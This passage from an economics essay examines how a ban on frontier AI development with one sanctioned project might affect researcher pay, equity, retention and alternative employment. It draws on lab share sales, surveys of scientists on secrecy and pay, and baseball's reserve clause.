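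Completed share sales are firmer evidence of money that people can spend. In May 2025 Anthropic let longer-serving staff sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 employees and other selected holders sold another $4.66 billion of shares, according to the prospectus figure in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At OpenAI, more than 600 employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, as 宁 reports. The average was roughly $11 million per seller.

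Researchers keep their existing savings even if a government closes the other labs and the sole remaining employer cuts pay. At a return of 3 per cent after inflation, $10 million produces $300,000 a year. A researcher with that much can compare the project's offer with early retirement, unpaid research or starting a charity, and the value of those options does not depend on what any employer offers.

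It also takes more money to compensate richer people for an unpleasant job. Suppose that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, as the logarithmic model assumes, and that a researcher dislikes a year of surveillance as much as losing 5 per cent of their wealth. A researcher with $1 million would want about $53,000 extra to accept it, and one with $20 million would want about $1.05 million. If researchers love frontier work, wealth helps the project, because the richer one would give up far more pay to keep doing it. Salary therefore does less to keep wealthy researchers, and the work and its conditions matter more.

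The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports, citing Axios, that Amodei has worried that large sums could affect Anthropic's ability to retain employees who are committed to its mission. It also reports that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Employees could face that situation under a ban on frontier development.

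### What a ban would do to unvested shares

Vesting usually takes years. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, joined in 2024 with an option on 14 million shares, a quarter of which vested after a year, with the rest vesting monthly over the next three. People who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested, so these awards work as deferred pay. On 30 September, the unvested options at Anthropic had paper gains of about $46 billion. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that because people at Anthropic knew what leaving would cost them, very few had left.

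That cost depends on the share price, which depends on the company's right to build new models. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 unvested shares. At the November offering price of $83, leaving would mean giving up $8.3 million. If a ban cut the price by 80 per cent, it would mean giving up $1.66 million. Options are worth something only while the share price is above the fixed price that the holder pays for each share. For Anthropic's options that price averaged $2.91, so the shares would have to fall by more than 96 per cent before the average option became worthless. Recent recruits with higher fixed prices would reach that point after a smaller fall.

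Staff could not easily sell their shares before a ban. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company next published results. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, often with a 60-day wait. A ban in the first weeks of trading would have left every employee still holding at least 90 per cent of their shares.

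It is hard to know how far the share price would fall. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it could keep selling its existing models if the law allowed. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that it also had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Shareholders receive only what is left after a company has paid its suppliers and lenders. Unless a ban also released Anthropic from those contracts, its shares could lose nearly all their value while it still had millions of customers.

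Two deals provide small precedents. Microsoft hired almost everyone at the start-up Inflection and paid the company about $650 million in fees. Founder Collective, a venture capital firm, estimated that early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money and that ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing. Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired its two founders, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The comparison is loose because both companies lost people but kept the legal right to train models. Still, ordinary employees' equity in Inflection did badly once the company could no longer compete at the frontier.

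A collapse in share prices would at first make it cheaper for the project to recruit researchers. A researcher who moves to the project gives up unvested shares and will want the project to replace their value, which costs little if the shares are nearly worthless. The collapse would also make researchers cheaper for trading firms and unsanctioned efforts to hire. Governments could respond by compensating researchers in instalments over several years, provided they did not join an unsanctioned effort. Half the paper gains on Anthropic's unvested options would be $23 billion, a large sum to ask taxpayers to give to people who are already rich.

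If the law instead made one existing company the project's contractor, that company's shares might hold their value or rise. Its staff would then still have a reason to stay, but researchers at the other labs would not.

### Moves between labs and length of stay

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, measured the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same lab two years later. It was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports these figures and adds that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Anthropic retained this share of its staff without matching Meta's largest offers. Amodei said that matching them would violate the company's principles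 of fairness.

People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles, produced more recent counts. 宁 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in the year to August 2026, a leaving rate of about 19 per cent. At that rate, Meta would have had around 4,100 research scientists, so the category must include many people who do not train frontier models. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent over the same period. Almost three-quarters of them had been there less than a year, and the median tenure was 0.8 years.

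One would expect a short median stay at a company that has just hired so many people. But if Anthropic grew from 100 researchers to 250, and only slightly more than a quarter of the 250 had been there over a year, then about a third of the original 100 had left. That is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's retention figure or with Benson's account of very few departures. The counts rely on keyword searches and on what people write in their profiles, which may explain the mismatch.

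Departures can come in groups. After Pang left Apple for Meta, at least three teammates followed. This resembles the spreading resignations in Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model. About a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025, when Pang's core team had 50 to 60 people.

The most useful records for a sole employer would separate people who switch labs from people who leave frontier work, and the reporting on ByteDance comes closest. According to ChinaTechNews, nearly 70 specialists left its Seed model team in a year, of whom about 30 joined Tencent and a smaller group went to Alibaba. Other former ByteDance staff founded companies, mostly outside the crowded business of training general models. So a fair number of experienced people will give up that work when investors offer enough money to start something else. A ban would leave many such start-ups legal,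 but investors might be less generous if AI models stopped improving so fast.

Today's salaries and moves between labs reflect a market where many employers compete for researchers, so they cannot show whether a researcher would join the project, work at a bank or retire early if the labs closed.

Labs retain employees mainly with money that they would forfeit by leaving. Some employees who receive large signing bonuses must repay part of them if they leave early. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters, generally does not enforce non-compete clauses, but British courts enforce reasonable ones. Google DeepMind has reportedly used both non-competes and long notice periods to delay moves to competitors. A delay of some months harms a researcher more in a fast-moving field than in most, because the knowledge they would bring to a new employer goes out of date.

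### How many people could lead a training run

Aaron Sines, a recruiter at the firm Razoroo, estimates that between 1,000 and 2,000 people worldwide can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. A Chinese recruiter told 36Kr that only 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. When ByteDance began recruiting intensively in 2024, it had a list of a few hundred target researchers. These estimates come from people who know the market, but they have no published method. Sines's estimate also counts everyone who can build a model, a broader group than those who can lead pre-training. Still, the figures agree fairly well with Scher and colleagues, who believe the critical group is in the hundreds.

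Scher and colleagues also estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which may already be too low. Anthropic alone grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, although that count includes lawyers, salespeople and administrators. The number of people who have helped train a large model also grows as new researchers join that work.

An employer can reduce its dependence on scarce researchers without paying them more. One ByteDance employee told 36Kr that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can continue the work if a competitor hires everyone on the other. The project could do the same so that losing any one researcher would do less damage, but it would then also be training more people whom an unsanctioned effort could recruit.

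### What the legal alternatives pay

Trading firms are probably the best-paid alternative for most researchers. First-year packages for people with doctorates in machine learning and related fields are $450,000 to $650,000, and sometimes as much as $800,000, according to a recruitment firm cited in *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. This is at or above the base salary of many Anthropic researchers in the visa filings, and the rest of the labs' pay is mostly shares. A project that paid salaries and gave no shares would compete with finance on fairly even terms. The European costing's average of €500,000 is in the same range as a trading firm's first-year package.

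Finance offers researchers some familiar conditions. Hudson River Trading, XTX Markets and Jane Street run their own data centres, and Capital Fund Management in Paris has a small lab whose members publish. Secrecy is also common. Charles Martinez of the trading firm G-Research admits that its staff can't tell friends at OpenAI what they have achieved. The project's secrecy rules might therefore deter a researcher considering a university much more than one considering a trading firm.

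People move between AI labs and trading firms. Several employees of Hudson River Trading have gone to OpenAI, and researchers from Two Sigma have joined Anthropic. A few Google DeepMind scientists have moved to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Labs currently hire more people from trading firms than they lose to them, as one would expect while labs can offer shares that might multiply in value.

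A ban might reduce pay in finance just when AI researchers needed it. The chief technology officer of Jump Trading calls AI labs its biggest competitor for staff. If the labs stopped hiring, trading firms could fill their posts for less. Trading firms also have a limited number of posts. G-Research employs about 1,000 people, so 2,000 researchers leaving AI labs would equal the whole staff of two firms that size.

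Applied AI companies could take more people, and in some places they already pay well. In Israel, the most sought-after AI researchers earn 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month, the business newspaper Globes reported in September 2026. Managers who set up AI teams and introduce the technology at companies earn 60,000 to 80,000, and developers who work with generative AI averaged 46,800 in the first half of 2025. The overlap in pay suggests that some Israeli researchers could leave model-building with only a small loss of salary. However, these are different jobs, and the figures exclude company shares.

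Chinese carmakers, drug companies and industrial groups have also begun to compete for AI specialists. Wu Tian, a vice-president at Baidu, left in October 2026 to lead an AI institute at Sany, which makes heavy machinery. These employers want people who can use AI to cut costs on a factory line, which suits engineers who have worked on products better than those who have only trained very large models. Small start-ups now match or exceed the cash pay of the large technology companies and add shares.

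Universities and public institutes generally pay much less than trading firms, so people who choose them must value something else, such as the freedom to publish. Researchers have moved both to and from these institutions. Liu Jing left a senior post on Baidu's Ernie model for the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, while Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by Ilya Sutskever, recruited Yair Carmon from Tel Aviv University. One Shanghai start-up recruited a doctoral student by promising a university post alongside the job. A New York University mathematics professor leads Capital Fund Management's lab and now also teaches in Paris. Some people can therefore return to a university, but a few prominent cases cannot show how many could.

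Moving to a university may also get harder with time, because universities choose staff largely by their publications, and a researcher who has spent five years under the project's secrecy rules would have few recent ones. Researchers who left in the first year would have the strongest applications, which gives people who value an academic career a reason to leave early or never join, even if the project's pay is high. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, might care less about publications, but they have few posts, and an international project might take over some of their work.

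Anthropic's prospectus lists US immigration policy as a risk to its recruitment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Foreign researchers whose right to stay in a country depends on a job there cannot simply resign and live on savings. They need another employer to sponsor them, so a sole employer can more easily keep them at low pay. If they lose the job and have to go home to a country outside the agreement, an open unsanctioned effort there could become their best offer.

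### Automated research and bargaining power

AI systems now do much of the coding at the labs. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as setting out a business plan centred on "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their own successors.

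Code is an imperfect measure of research. A model can write more of it than a task needs, and much of the code may involve few of the decisions about which experiments to run. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish such figures, because it sells Claude to other companies as a way to get more work from each employee. It has more than 600 job openings and describes competition for staff as exceptionally intense, so automation there has so far coincided with more jobs and high pay. But the company's revenue was growing extremely fast, and a project with a fixed budget might use the same technology to employ fewer people.

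In the earlier example, a sole employer has 1,000 researchers at $1.8 million each, with an elasticity of 1.5. If AI doubles what each researcher can do, the effect on pay depends on whether the amount of research is fixed. If it is fixed, the project needs only 500 people and can fill those posts at about $1.13 million, a 37 per cent pay cut. If the project can use any amount of research at the same value, each researcher's marginal product rises from $3 million to $6 million. The best salary for the project then doubles to $3.6 million, and it would want about 2,800 people.

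Which result is closer probably depends on the supply of chips. Automated researchers can suggest many more experiments than a project has the computing power to run. If chips are scarce, the project would have little use for more people to write and launch experiments, but it would need people with good judgement about which ones to run. If twenty people directed all €13 billion of chips in the European costing, each would be responsible for €650 million of equipment. They could demand very high pay, and a group that small could easily bargain together.

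How long researchers kept their advantage would depend on where the knowledge was stored. Much of a researcher's value today comes from remembering which data their team discarded and which experiments failed, and papers and code do not record all of these details. When AI systems run the experiments, they can keep a full record that stays with the project. A replacement could then learn the job faster, and the project would lose less when a researcher resigned.

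Automation could help an unsanctioned effort more than the legal project, because a hidden team gains from being small. On the earlier assumptions, if AI systems let a hidden team shrink from 35 people to five, it would save $136 million a year in pay, and its yearly chance of exposure would fall from 30 to 5 per cent. It could also offer each of the five far more money.

A hidden team would need capable AI systems to automate its research. The legal project would control the best ones, so the team would have to steal a model or use one that anyone can download. Running many automated researchers would also take up chips that the team needed for training. Human researchers would be easier to find. If automation let the legal project shrink from 1,000 researchers to 500, the other 500 would be looking for work, and the hidden team would need only a handful of them.

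## Surveys and experiments on what researchers will accept

Economists can study how far pay could fall before researchers gave up frontier work by asking people which of several jobs they would take, or by varying the pay in real offers and recording who accepts. They have mostly done this with biologists, new PhDs and public servants. The results help to estimate how much pay people will give up for work they prefer. The earlier examples used invented figures for this.

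### Several offers to one scientist

Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those of scientists who may not can be misleading, because the best scientists often get both freedom to publish and high pay. Suppose a strong biologist has two offers of $120,000 from companies that allow publishing and one of $138,000 from a company that forbids it. A weaker biologist has one offer of $70,000 with publishing and two of $80,000 without. Each would give up about an eighth of the higher salary by taking a job that allows publishing. Yet the average offer is about $103,000 with publishing and $99,000 without, which wrongly suggests that employers pay more for jobs that allow it.

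Scott Stern's 2004 article *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* avoided this problem by comparing the offers each person received. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and looking for a long-term job. According to Williams's 2015 lecture slides on the article, *Scientific workforce*, 66 of them had more than one offer, with 164 offers between them. Stern recorded whether each employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects.

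A simple comparison across all the offers did not show the expected discount for research-oriented jobs, but these jobs did pay less when Stern compared each person's offers with one another. The difference remained when he left out universities, which differ from companies in many other ways. Accepted and rejected offers looked comparable, so the result probably doesn't come from low offers that employers didn't expect anyone to take. But the sample is small, and research-oriented jobs may have had other attractions that the survey missed.

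Stern's model also allows for an effect in the opposite direction. Scientists who publish may be more productive, and their employer may share some of the gain with them. Suppose a scientist would give up $20,000 a year to be able to publish, publishing adds $15,000 to the employer's output, and the scientist receives a third of that. The open job then pays only $15,000 less than the closed one, so the pay gap understates the value the scientist places on publishing by $5,000. A sole employer might be able to keep the scientist's $5,000 share too, because the scientist could not use a rival's offer to demand it.

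### The price of secrecy

In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about their preferences shortly before they entered the job market. For an earlier version, described in *The Price of Silence*, they asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary each would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish.

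In the larger survey, the median scientist wanted 18 per cent more pay to take a job that did not allow publishing, but 24 per cent wanted nothing extra (Harvard Business Review, 2015). Among the people most likely to look for industrial research jobs, more than a third would give up publishing for no extra pay. Other scientists would not give it up at almost any salary.

If frontier researchers had the same preferences as the whole sample, about 1,200 of the 5,000 technical staff estimated by Scher and colleagues would accept secrecy without extra pay. A project with 500 posts could in principle fill them all from this group. A project that wanted to keep half of the 5,000 might have to raise its salary by 18 per cent. If it paid everyone the same, staff who did not mind secrecy would also get the increase.

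The 500 researchers who are cheapest to hire would probably not be the most able. Sauermann and Roach found that people who considered themselves highly able, and people who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing and also wanted higher pay when publishing was allowed. Participants rated their own ability, but the pattern suggests that a project that chooses staff by how little they mind its rules could miss some of the best researchers.

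In the earlier example of a sole employer, suppose secrecy makes every researcher want 18 per cent more pay. The labour supply elasticity is still 1.5, so the salary that gives the employer the largest surplus remains $1.8 million. At that salary it would lose 22 per cent of its staff, but keeping everyone would require about $2.12 million each and leave it with a smaller surplus. A researcher whose present lab already restricts publishing would need less compensation, so the real effect could be much smaller.

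How much researchers value publishing also depends on why they want to publish. In the survey, people who cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society put a higher price on publishing, while people who cared more about money put a lower one. Some scientists may also see papers as a way to get a better-paid job later. Under a ban, a paper could no longer attract an offer from another frontier lab, but it could still help someone get a university post. Secrecy would therefore most hurt the researchers who were already thinking of leaving.

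In 2016 Apple began to open up its previously secret AI research to help it attract and retain researchers, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported. That was a decade ago, and trading firms now hire machine-learning PhDs into secretive jobs at high salaries. Apple also had to compete with companies that let their researchers publish, whereas the project would not.

### Equipment and freedom to choose projects

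*A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and had a weaker "taste for science", than those who preferred universities. Most frontier researchers have already chosen industry, so compared with the average PhD, they may mind a pay cut more and being unable to publish less. The project could offer them computing power that no other legal employer had, which may matter a lot to people with these preferences.

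Some able graduates already accept lower pay for interesting work. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes a study, co-written by Sauermann, in which high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20 per cent less than their peers at established firms. Those at start-ups highly valued autonomy and the chance to work with cutting-edge technology. A frontier project would have the technology, but one organised like MAGIC, with sealed compartments and strict rules, would offer little autonomy. The study compares different people, so its 20 per cent gap is weaker evidence of a pay discount than Stern's comparison of offers made to the same person.

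A model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also describes, sets out what an employer pays for control over research. A scientist would work for a wage *R* if free to choose the approach. Being told to use an approach they dislike is as bad as losing *z* in pay, and α is the chance that they would have chosen the most practical approach anyway. An employer that insists on the practical approach has to pay:

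wage = *R* + (1 − α) × *z*

If *R* is $600,000, *z* is $300,000 and the scientist agrees with the employer 60 per cent of the time, the employer must pay $720,000, of which $120,000 is the price of control. The project could save that $120,000 by letting researchers choose their own approach, but it would have to accept some work that did not advance its goals. Safety rules might also prevent it from offering much choice.

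### Moving to another topic

Many researchers who left the project would have to change what they studied as well as where they worked. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topics. It used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside money for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topic, then looked at who applied and how much money was available.

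Scientists responded much more to the topic than to the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the 1 per cent of scientists whose past work was closest to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a 30 per cent change of direction would take about $4 million in funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead describes a change of one standard deviation, which required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

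This is a fairly modest change. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who moves to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and general approach. Such a researcher keeps most of their methods and still wants a lot of money to change, so AI researchers may not find it easier to move just because machine-learning methods work on many problems.

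The $4 million is a grant that pays for a laboratory's staff and equipment, and the scientists in Myers's study could refuse it and continue with their old topic. Researchers who leave the project could not continue their old work, because the law would prohibit it everywhere else. Moving 2,000 of them into other sciences therefore need not cost an extra $1 million each, or $2 billion in total, per year. The ban itself would provide much of the incentive to switch that the money provides in the study.

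The difficulty of changing topic would instead affect what researchers would accept. If moving to drug discovery means several unproductive years, a researcher may stay at the project after a pay cut that would otherwise make them leave. This would lower the elasticity and give the project more power over pay. The same difficulty would also help an unsanctioned effort recruit former staff, because it could let them return to the topic they already know.

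Temporary support might not solve this. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed for unrelated budgetary reasons. Winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Unlike former frontier researchers, the winners could legally return to their old topics. Even so, if a government paid researchers to move into materials science for four years, some might look for frontier work when the money ran out.

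Governments also have few examples to copy. Myers knows of no grant from a major science funder meant simply to help a laboratory change its focus. Funders nearly always expect papers and results, which someone learning a new field will be slow to produce. Support for displaced AI researchers might work better if it covered a period of retraining before requiring publications.

### Higher pay and applicants' motives

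A project might worry that high salaries would attract people who care only about money. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi tested this in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), during a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico. The programme advertised at 113 schools in 106 places, and the study covered 1,920 people. The advertised salary was 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 places chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos (about $375) in the other 41. These figures are from *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty.

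Applicants took exams that measured intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher salary attracted people who had better scores and were more inclined towards public service. Applicants for a government job have a reason to appear public-spirited, but this was true at both salaries. Dal Bó and colleagues then chose at random who received a job offer. People were more likely to accept at the higher salary, which implied a labour supply elasticity of around 2. Under the pay formula, an employer facing that elasticity would pay workers two-thirds of their marginal product.

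Applicants were much less likely to accept a post that was far away or in a less attractive municipality. Higher pay helped fill those posts. An international project could face the same problem if it put its laboratory at a remote, secure site, especially in recruiting researchers whose partners also have careers.

A study in Uganda had a less reassuring result. Erika Deserranno's 2019 article studied recruitment for a new job as a village health promoter, in which recruiters advertised different levels of expected earnings. Higher advertised earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged some of the most socially minded people, who took the pay as a sign that the job would do less for the community. Losing them mattered because they tended to stay longer and perform better.

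Nava Ashraf and co-authors varied the advertisements for a new health job in Zambia but kept the salary the same. Some advertisements emphasised career prospects and others service to the community. Their 2020 article reports that the career advertisements attracted applicants who were less socially minded on average. But the people recruiters hired from that group were more able and no less socially minded than those hired through the service advertisements, and they did better work.

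These findings are compatible. In Uganda, the job was new and people used the pay to guess what it was for. Mexican applicants already had a reasonable idea of what government work involved, so they probably inferred less about its purpose from a higher salary. The Zambian result also depended on selection after people had applied. Suppose an advertisement attracts ten extra applicants, eight who care only about their careers and two who are both able and public-spirited. The average applicant becomes less public-spirited, but a recruiter with two posts can still hire the two who are both able and public-spirited.

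An AI project would be new, as the Ugandan job was, so researchers might infer its aims from its salaries. They could take very high pay as a sign that governments wanted to win a race, or very low pay as a sign that governments did not take the work seriously. But researchers could also draw on the treaty, public debate and their friends' opinions, so pay would probably be a weaker signal than it was in a Ugandan village. The project could leave applicants less to guess by publishing its purpose and safety rules before it advertised any salaries.

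Selection would be harder for the project than it was in Zambia. A research test can identify able people, but applicants to a safety-minded project would know which answers about safety the interviewers wanted to hear. Past behaviour, such as turning down a better-paid job on principle, would be better evidence, but few young researchers would have a long enough record to judge.

### Staff who no longer see rival offers

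The pay at which people leave also depends on what they believe they could earn elsewhere. Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer compared German workers' beliefs about their outside options with estimates of what those options would pay. Workers based their beliefs too heavily on their current wage. Those who would see a 10 per cent change in pay from moving expected a change of only about 1 per cent. Workers who were told what similar workers earned corrected their beliefs and changed their plans to search for a job or negotiate.

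Suppose the project pays a researcher $600,000 and a trading firm would pay $900,000. If the researcher makes the same mistake as the German workers, they will expect only about $630,000 from the trading firm and may not apply. The project could then keep them at a lower salary than the theory predicts. Staff would be most likely to make this mistake if they worked in isolation and had never worked anywhere else. People who joined from today's labs have heard many offers and would probably be better informed, at least at first.

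The same mistake could make well-paid researchers leave. A researcher might earn $1.8 million at the project when their best legal alternative pays $500,000. If they recognise only a tenth of that gap, they will expect about $1.67 million elsewhere, and may resign over a disagreement they would otherwise tolerate. They would learn what legal jobs actually pay only after leaving, when an illegal recruiter might approach them. This example applies the German result to a pay gap far larger than those of ordinary workers, but it suggests that the project should want its staff to know what legal jobs pay.

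The project could not rely on researchers staying unaware of what they could earn elsewhere, because they could find out from a single recruiter's message. Trading firms and unsanctioned efforts would both have an obvious reason to contact them. A researcher who learned that the project had underpaid them for years might also feel less loyal to it, and so accept a smaller illegal offer.

### From student salaries to frontier pay

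No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked frontier AI researchers how much pay they would give up for a mission they believed in, more computing power or the right to publish. The results for PhD candidates are hard to apply to them because frontier researchers earn far more. A graduate who wants 18 per cent more than a $100,000 salary to work in secret wants an extra $18,000. A researcher on $2 million might want the same percentage, which is $360,000, or the same $18,000, which is less than 1 per cent of pay. The logarithmic model used earlier supports using the percentage, but the survey of PhD candidates did not test this.

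The Mexican experiment varied pay by a more useful proportion, because its lower salary was 25 per cent below the higher one, close to the 30 per cent fall in the example with four labs. However, each site advertised only one salary, so nobody who was earning 5,000 pesos had their pay cut. Existing staff might react more strongly to a cut than new applicants do to a low offer, particularly if they have bought houses and made other plans based on the old salary.

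Most survey respondents also faced no consequences for their answers. A student who says that no salary could make them give up publishing might change their mind when the only good offer comes from a secretive company. Frontier researchers would have another reason to exaggerate if they knew that the project would use the survey to set their pay. They would also have good reason to understate their interest in illegal offers. Economists have few ways around these problems, though in one survey Russian weapons scientists, who have dangerous skills, did at least answer a similar question.

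A better survey could ask each researcher to choose between pairs of jobs that differed in pay, computing power, secrecy and control over projects. It could include pay cuts of 30 and 60 per cent, and compare the answers of people with and without large savings. The choices would still be hypothetical, but economists could check them against real offers that researchers accepted or refused, like those Stern studied for biologists.

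### Whether alignment researchers would accept less

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, might join a safety-minded project for less money than other researchers would, because they share its goal. None of these studies separates them from other AI researchers, so this claim rests mostly on analogy. Workers in several fields accept lower pay for jobs they like, and the discount of around a fifth at start-ups gives a rough idea of how large the difference might be.

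The high retention rate that SignalFire measured at Anthropic seems to give the claim only limited support, because it covers all kinds of employees, many of whom owned shares that were rising fast in value. A researcher who turned down $5 million from Meta while holding $10 million of unvested Anthropic shares may have stayed out of loyalty, or just because the shares were worth more than the offer.

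In Sauermann and Roach's survey, by contrast, scientists who wanted to contribute to society asked for more money to give up publishing. An alignment researcher who thinks every developer should know how to make AI safer may feel the same way, and might accept low pay on an open project but want high pay on a secret one. Someone who worries that their results could help people build dangerous systems might prefer secrecy and ask for nothing extra.

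Alignment researchers may also have legal alternatives they like better. They could continue some of their work on models below the threshold, where the law allowed it. Suppose an alignment researcher could earn $250,000 at a safety charity and values its mission at another $500,000 a year. If they value the project's mission at $400,000, they will join for anything above $350,000. A specialist in training algorithms who could earn $700,000 at a trading firm and values the project's work at $200,000 will want more than $500,000. The alignment researcher is cheaper to hire in this case, even though they prefer the charity's mission.

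The result changes if the alignment researcher comes to think the project is reckless. If avoiding work there is now worth $400,000 a year to them, they will want at least $1.15 million to stay. Because many alignment researchers would judge the same safety decisions, they might change their minds at about the same time. A project that relied on their goodwill to keep salaries low could lose much of its safety staff soon after a decision they considered dangerous, when it would need them most.

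## Case histories of occupations with one dominant employer

In a few occupations, people have spent their whole careers with only one employer that could legally hire them for their main skill. American baseball clubs created this situation for players by agreement among themselves. The US government created it by law for nuclear weapons designers, and in practice for air traffic controllers.

### Baseball players under the reserve clause

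According to Hill and Spellman's *Professional Baseball* (1983), a player normally signed a one-year contract with a "reserve clause", which let the club renew it for the next season. The club chose the new salary, provided it was at least 75 per cent of his current pay. It could keep renewing the contract for as long as he played, or sell or trade him to another club, which then had the same rights over him. There were 24 major league clubs in 1976, but each player could work for only one of them.

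In 1922 the Supreme Court exempted baseball from antitrust law because it did not consider the sport a commercial enterprise. Dollars & Sense's *Depreciating the National Pastime* describes that exemption as the basis of the clubs' power over players.

Clubs negotiated with each player separately. A player's only form of protest was to refuse to play, which often just cost him his salary. Gerald Scully's 1974 article *Pay and Performance in Major League Baseball* estimated how much the clubs gained from this. As HuffPost explains, Scully first calculated how much players' performance affected winning, then how much winning affected a club's revenue.

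For hitters, Scully measured performance by slugging average, which gives more credit for longer hits. Each point (0.001) added to a team's slugging average raised its winning percentage by about 0.92 points, and each of those points brought in about $10,330 a year. A point of slugging was therefore worth about $9,500. A hitter with an average of 0.340 who took a twelfth of his team's turns at bat contributed about 28 points to the team's average, worth roughly $270,000. After subtracting training costs and other expenses, Scully concluded that the average player earned about 20 per cent of what he was worth, according to the American Economic Association's *The Impact of Injuries on Player Valuation* (2016).

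That is a markdown of 80 per cent, larger than any in the studies of nurses and teachers. At the same ratio, an AI researcher with a marginal product of $3 million would earn $600,000. But Scully probably overestimated what players were worth to their clubs. He counted everything a hitter produced as a gain to the club, although a club that lost the hitter would have replaced him with someone who could also hit.

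Few players left baseball over pay. In the best-known protest, Curt Flood refused to join the Philadelphia Phillies after his club traded him there in 1969. He sat out the 1970 season without pay and sued, but lost in the Supreme Court. The number of jobs did not shrink, because each club had a fixed number of roster spots and could pay each player a different amount. This fits the earlier example of an employer that bargains with each person separately.

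The players' union eventually ended the system. After a strike in 1972, the clubs agreed to let a neutral arbitrator settle salary disputes by choosing one side's final offer. In December 1975 another arbitrator, Peter Seitz, ruled that two pitchers who had played a season without signing new contracts were free to join any club. The clubs appealed to the courts and lost. An agreement in July 1976 let players who signed new contracts become free agents when those contracts ended, provided they had six years' service.

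Hill and Spellman obtained confidential data on players' contracts for 1976 and 1977. Average pay, including bonuses and benefits, rose 42 per cent in a year, from $54,330 to $77,292, while consumer prices rose 6.5 per cent. Clubs also began to offer long contracts to keep their best players. One player had a multi-year contract in 1975, and 281 players had signed such contracts by the 1977 season. Free agents earned more than other players of similar ability and experience, and pay followed performance more closely than before.

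Going from 1977 pay back to 1976 pay would be a cut of 30 per cent, which happens to match the earlier example in which one employer replaces four labs. The full effect of the reserve clause was probably larger, since only a small group of players had become free agents by 1977, and some clubs had already raised their offers in 1976 because they expected the old system to end. But two new clubs joined the league in 1977, and the extra demand for players may also have raised pay a little.

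*Are baseball players paid their marginal products?* examined the 1986 and 1987 seasons and found that experienced players earned roughly what they added to revenue, while young players earned less. Free agency could explain the difference, since players with less than six years' service still could not choose their club. The result is harder to interpret because arbitrators later found that the clubs had secretly agreed not to compete for free agents in those years. The clubs paid $280 million to settle the claims. Some experienced players may have been protected by long contracts they had signed earlier. Several contractors on a single AI project could also secretly agree not to compete for researchers.

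In *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era*, the technology essayist Rohit Krishnan compares today's AI salaries to those of baseball's free agents and notes that top AI researchers now have agents too. A ban on competing labs would take away the rival bids that make an agent useful. It would still leave researchers far better placed than the players of 1970, because a trading firm may pay a machine-learning PhD more than $450,000 in the first year, while hitting a baseball has almost no value in any other job. Scully's 20 per cent is therefore better treated as an extreme case than as a forecast for AI.

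### Nuclear weapons designers

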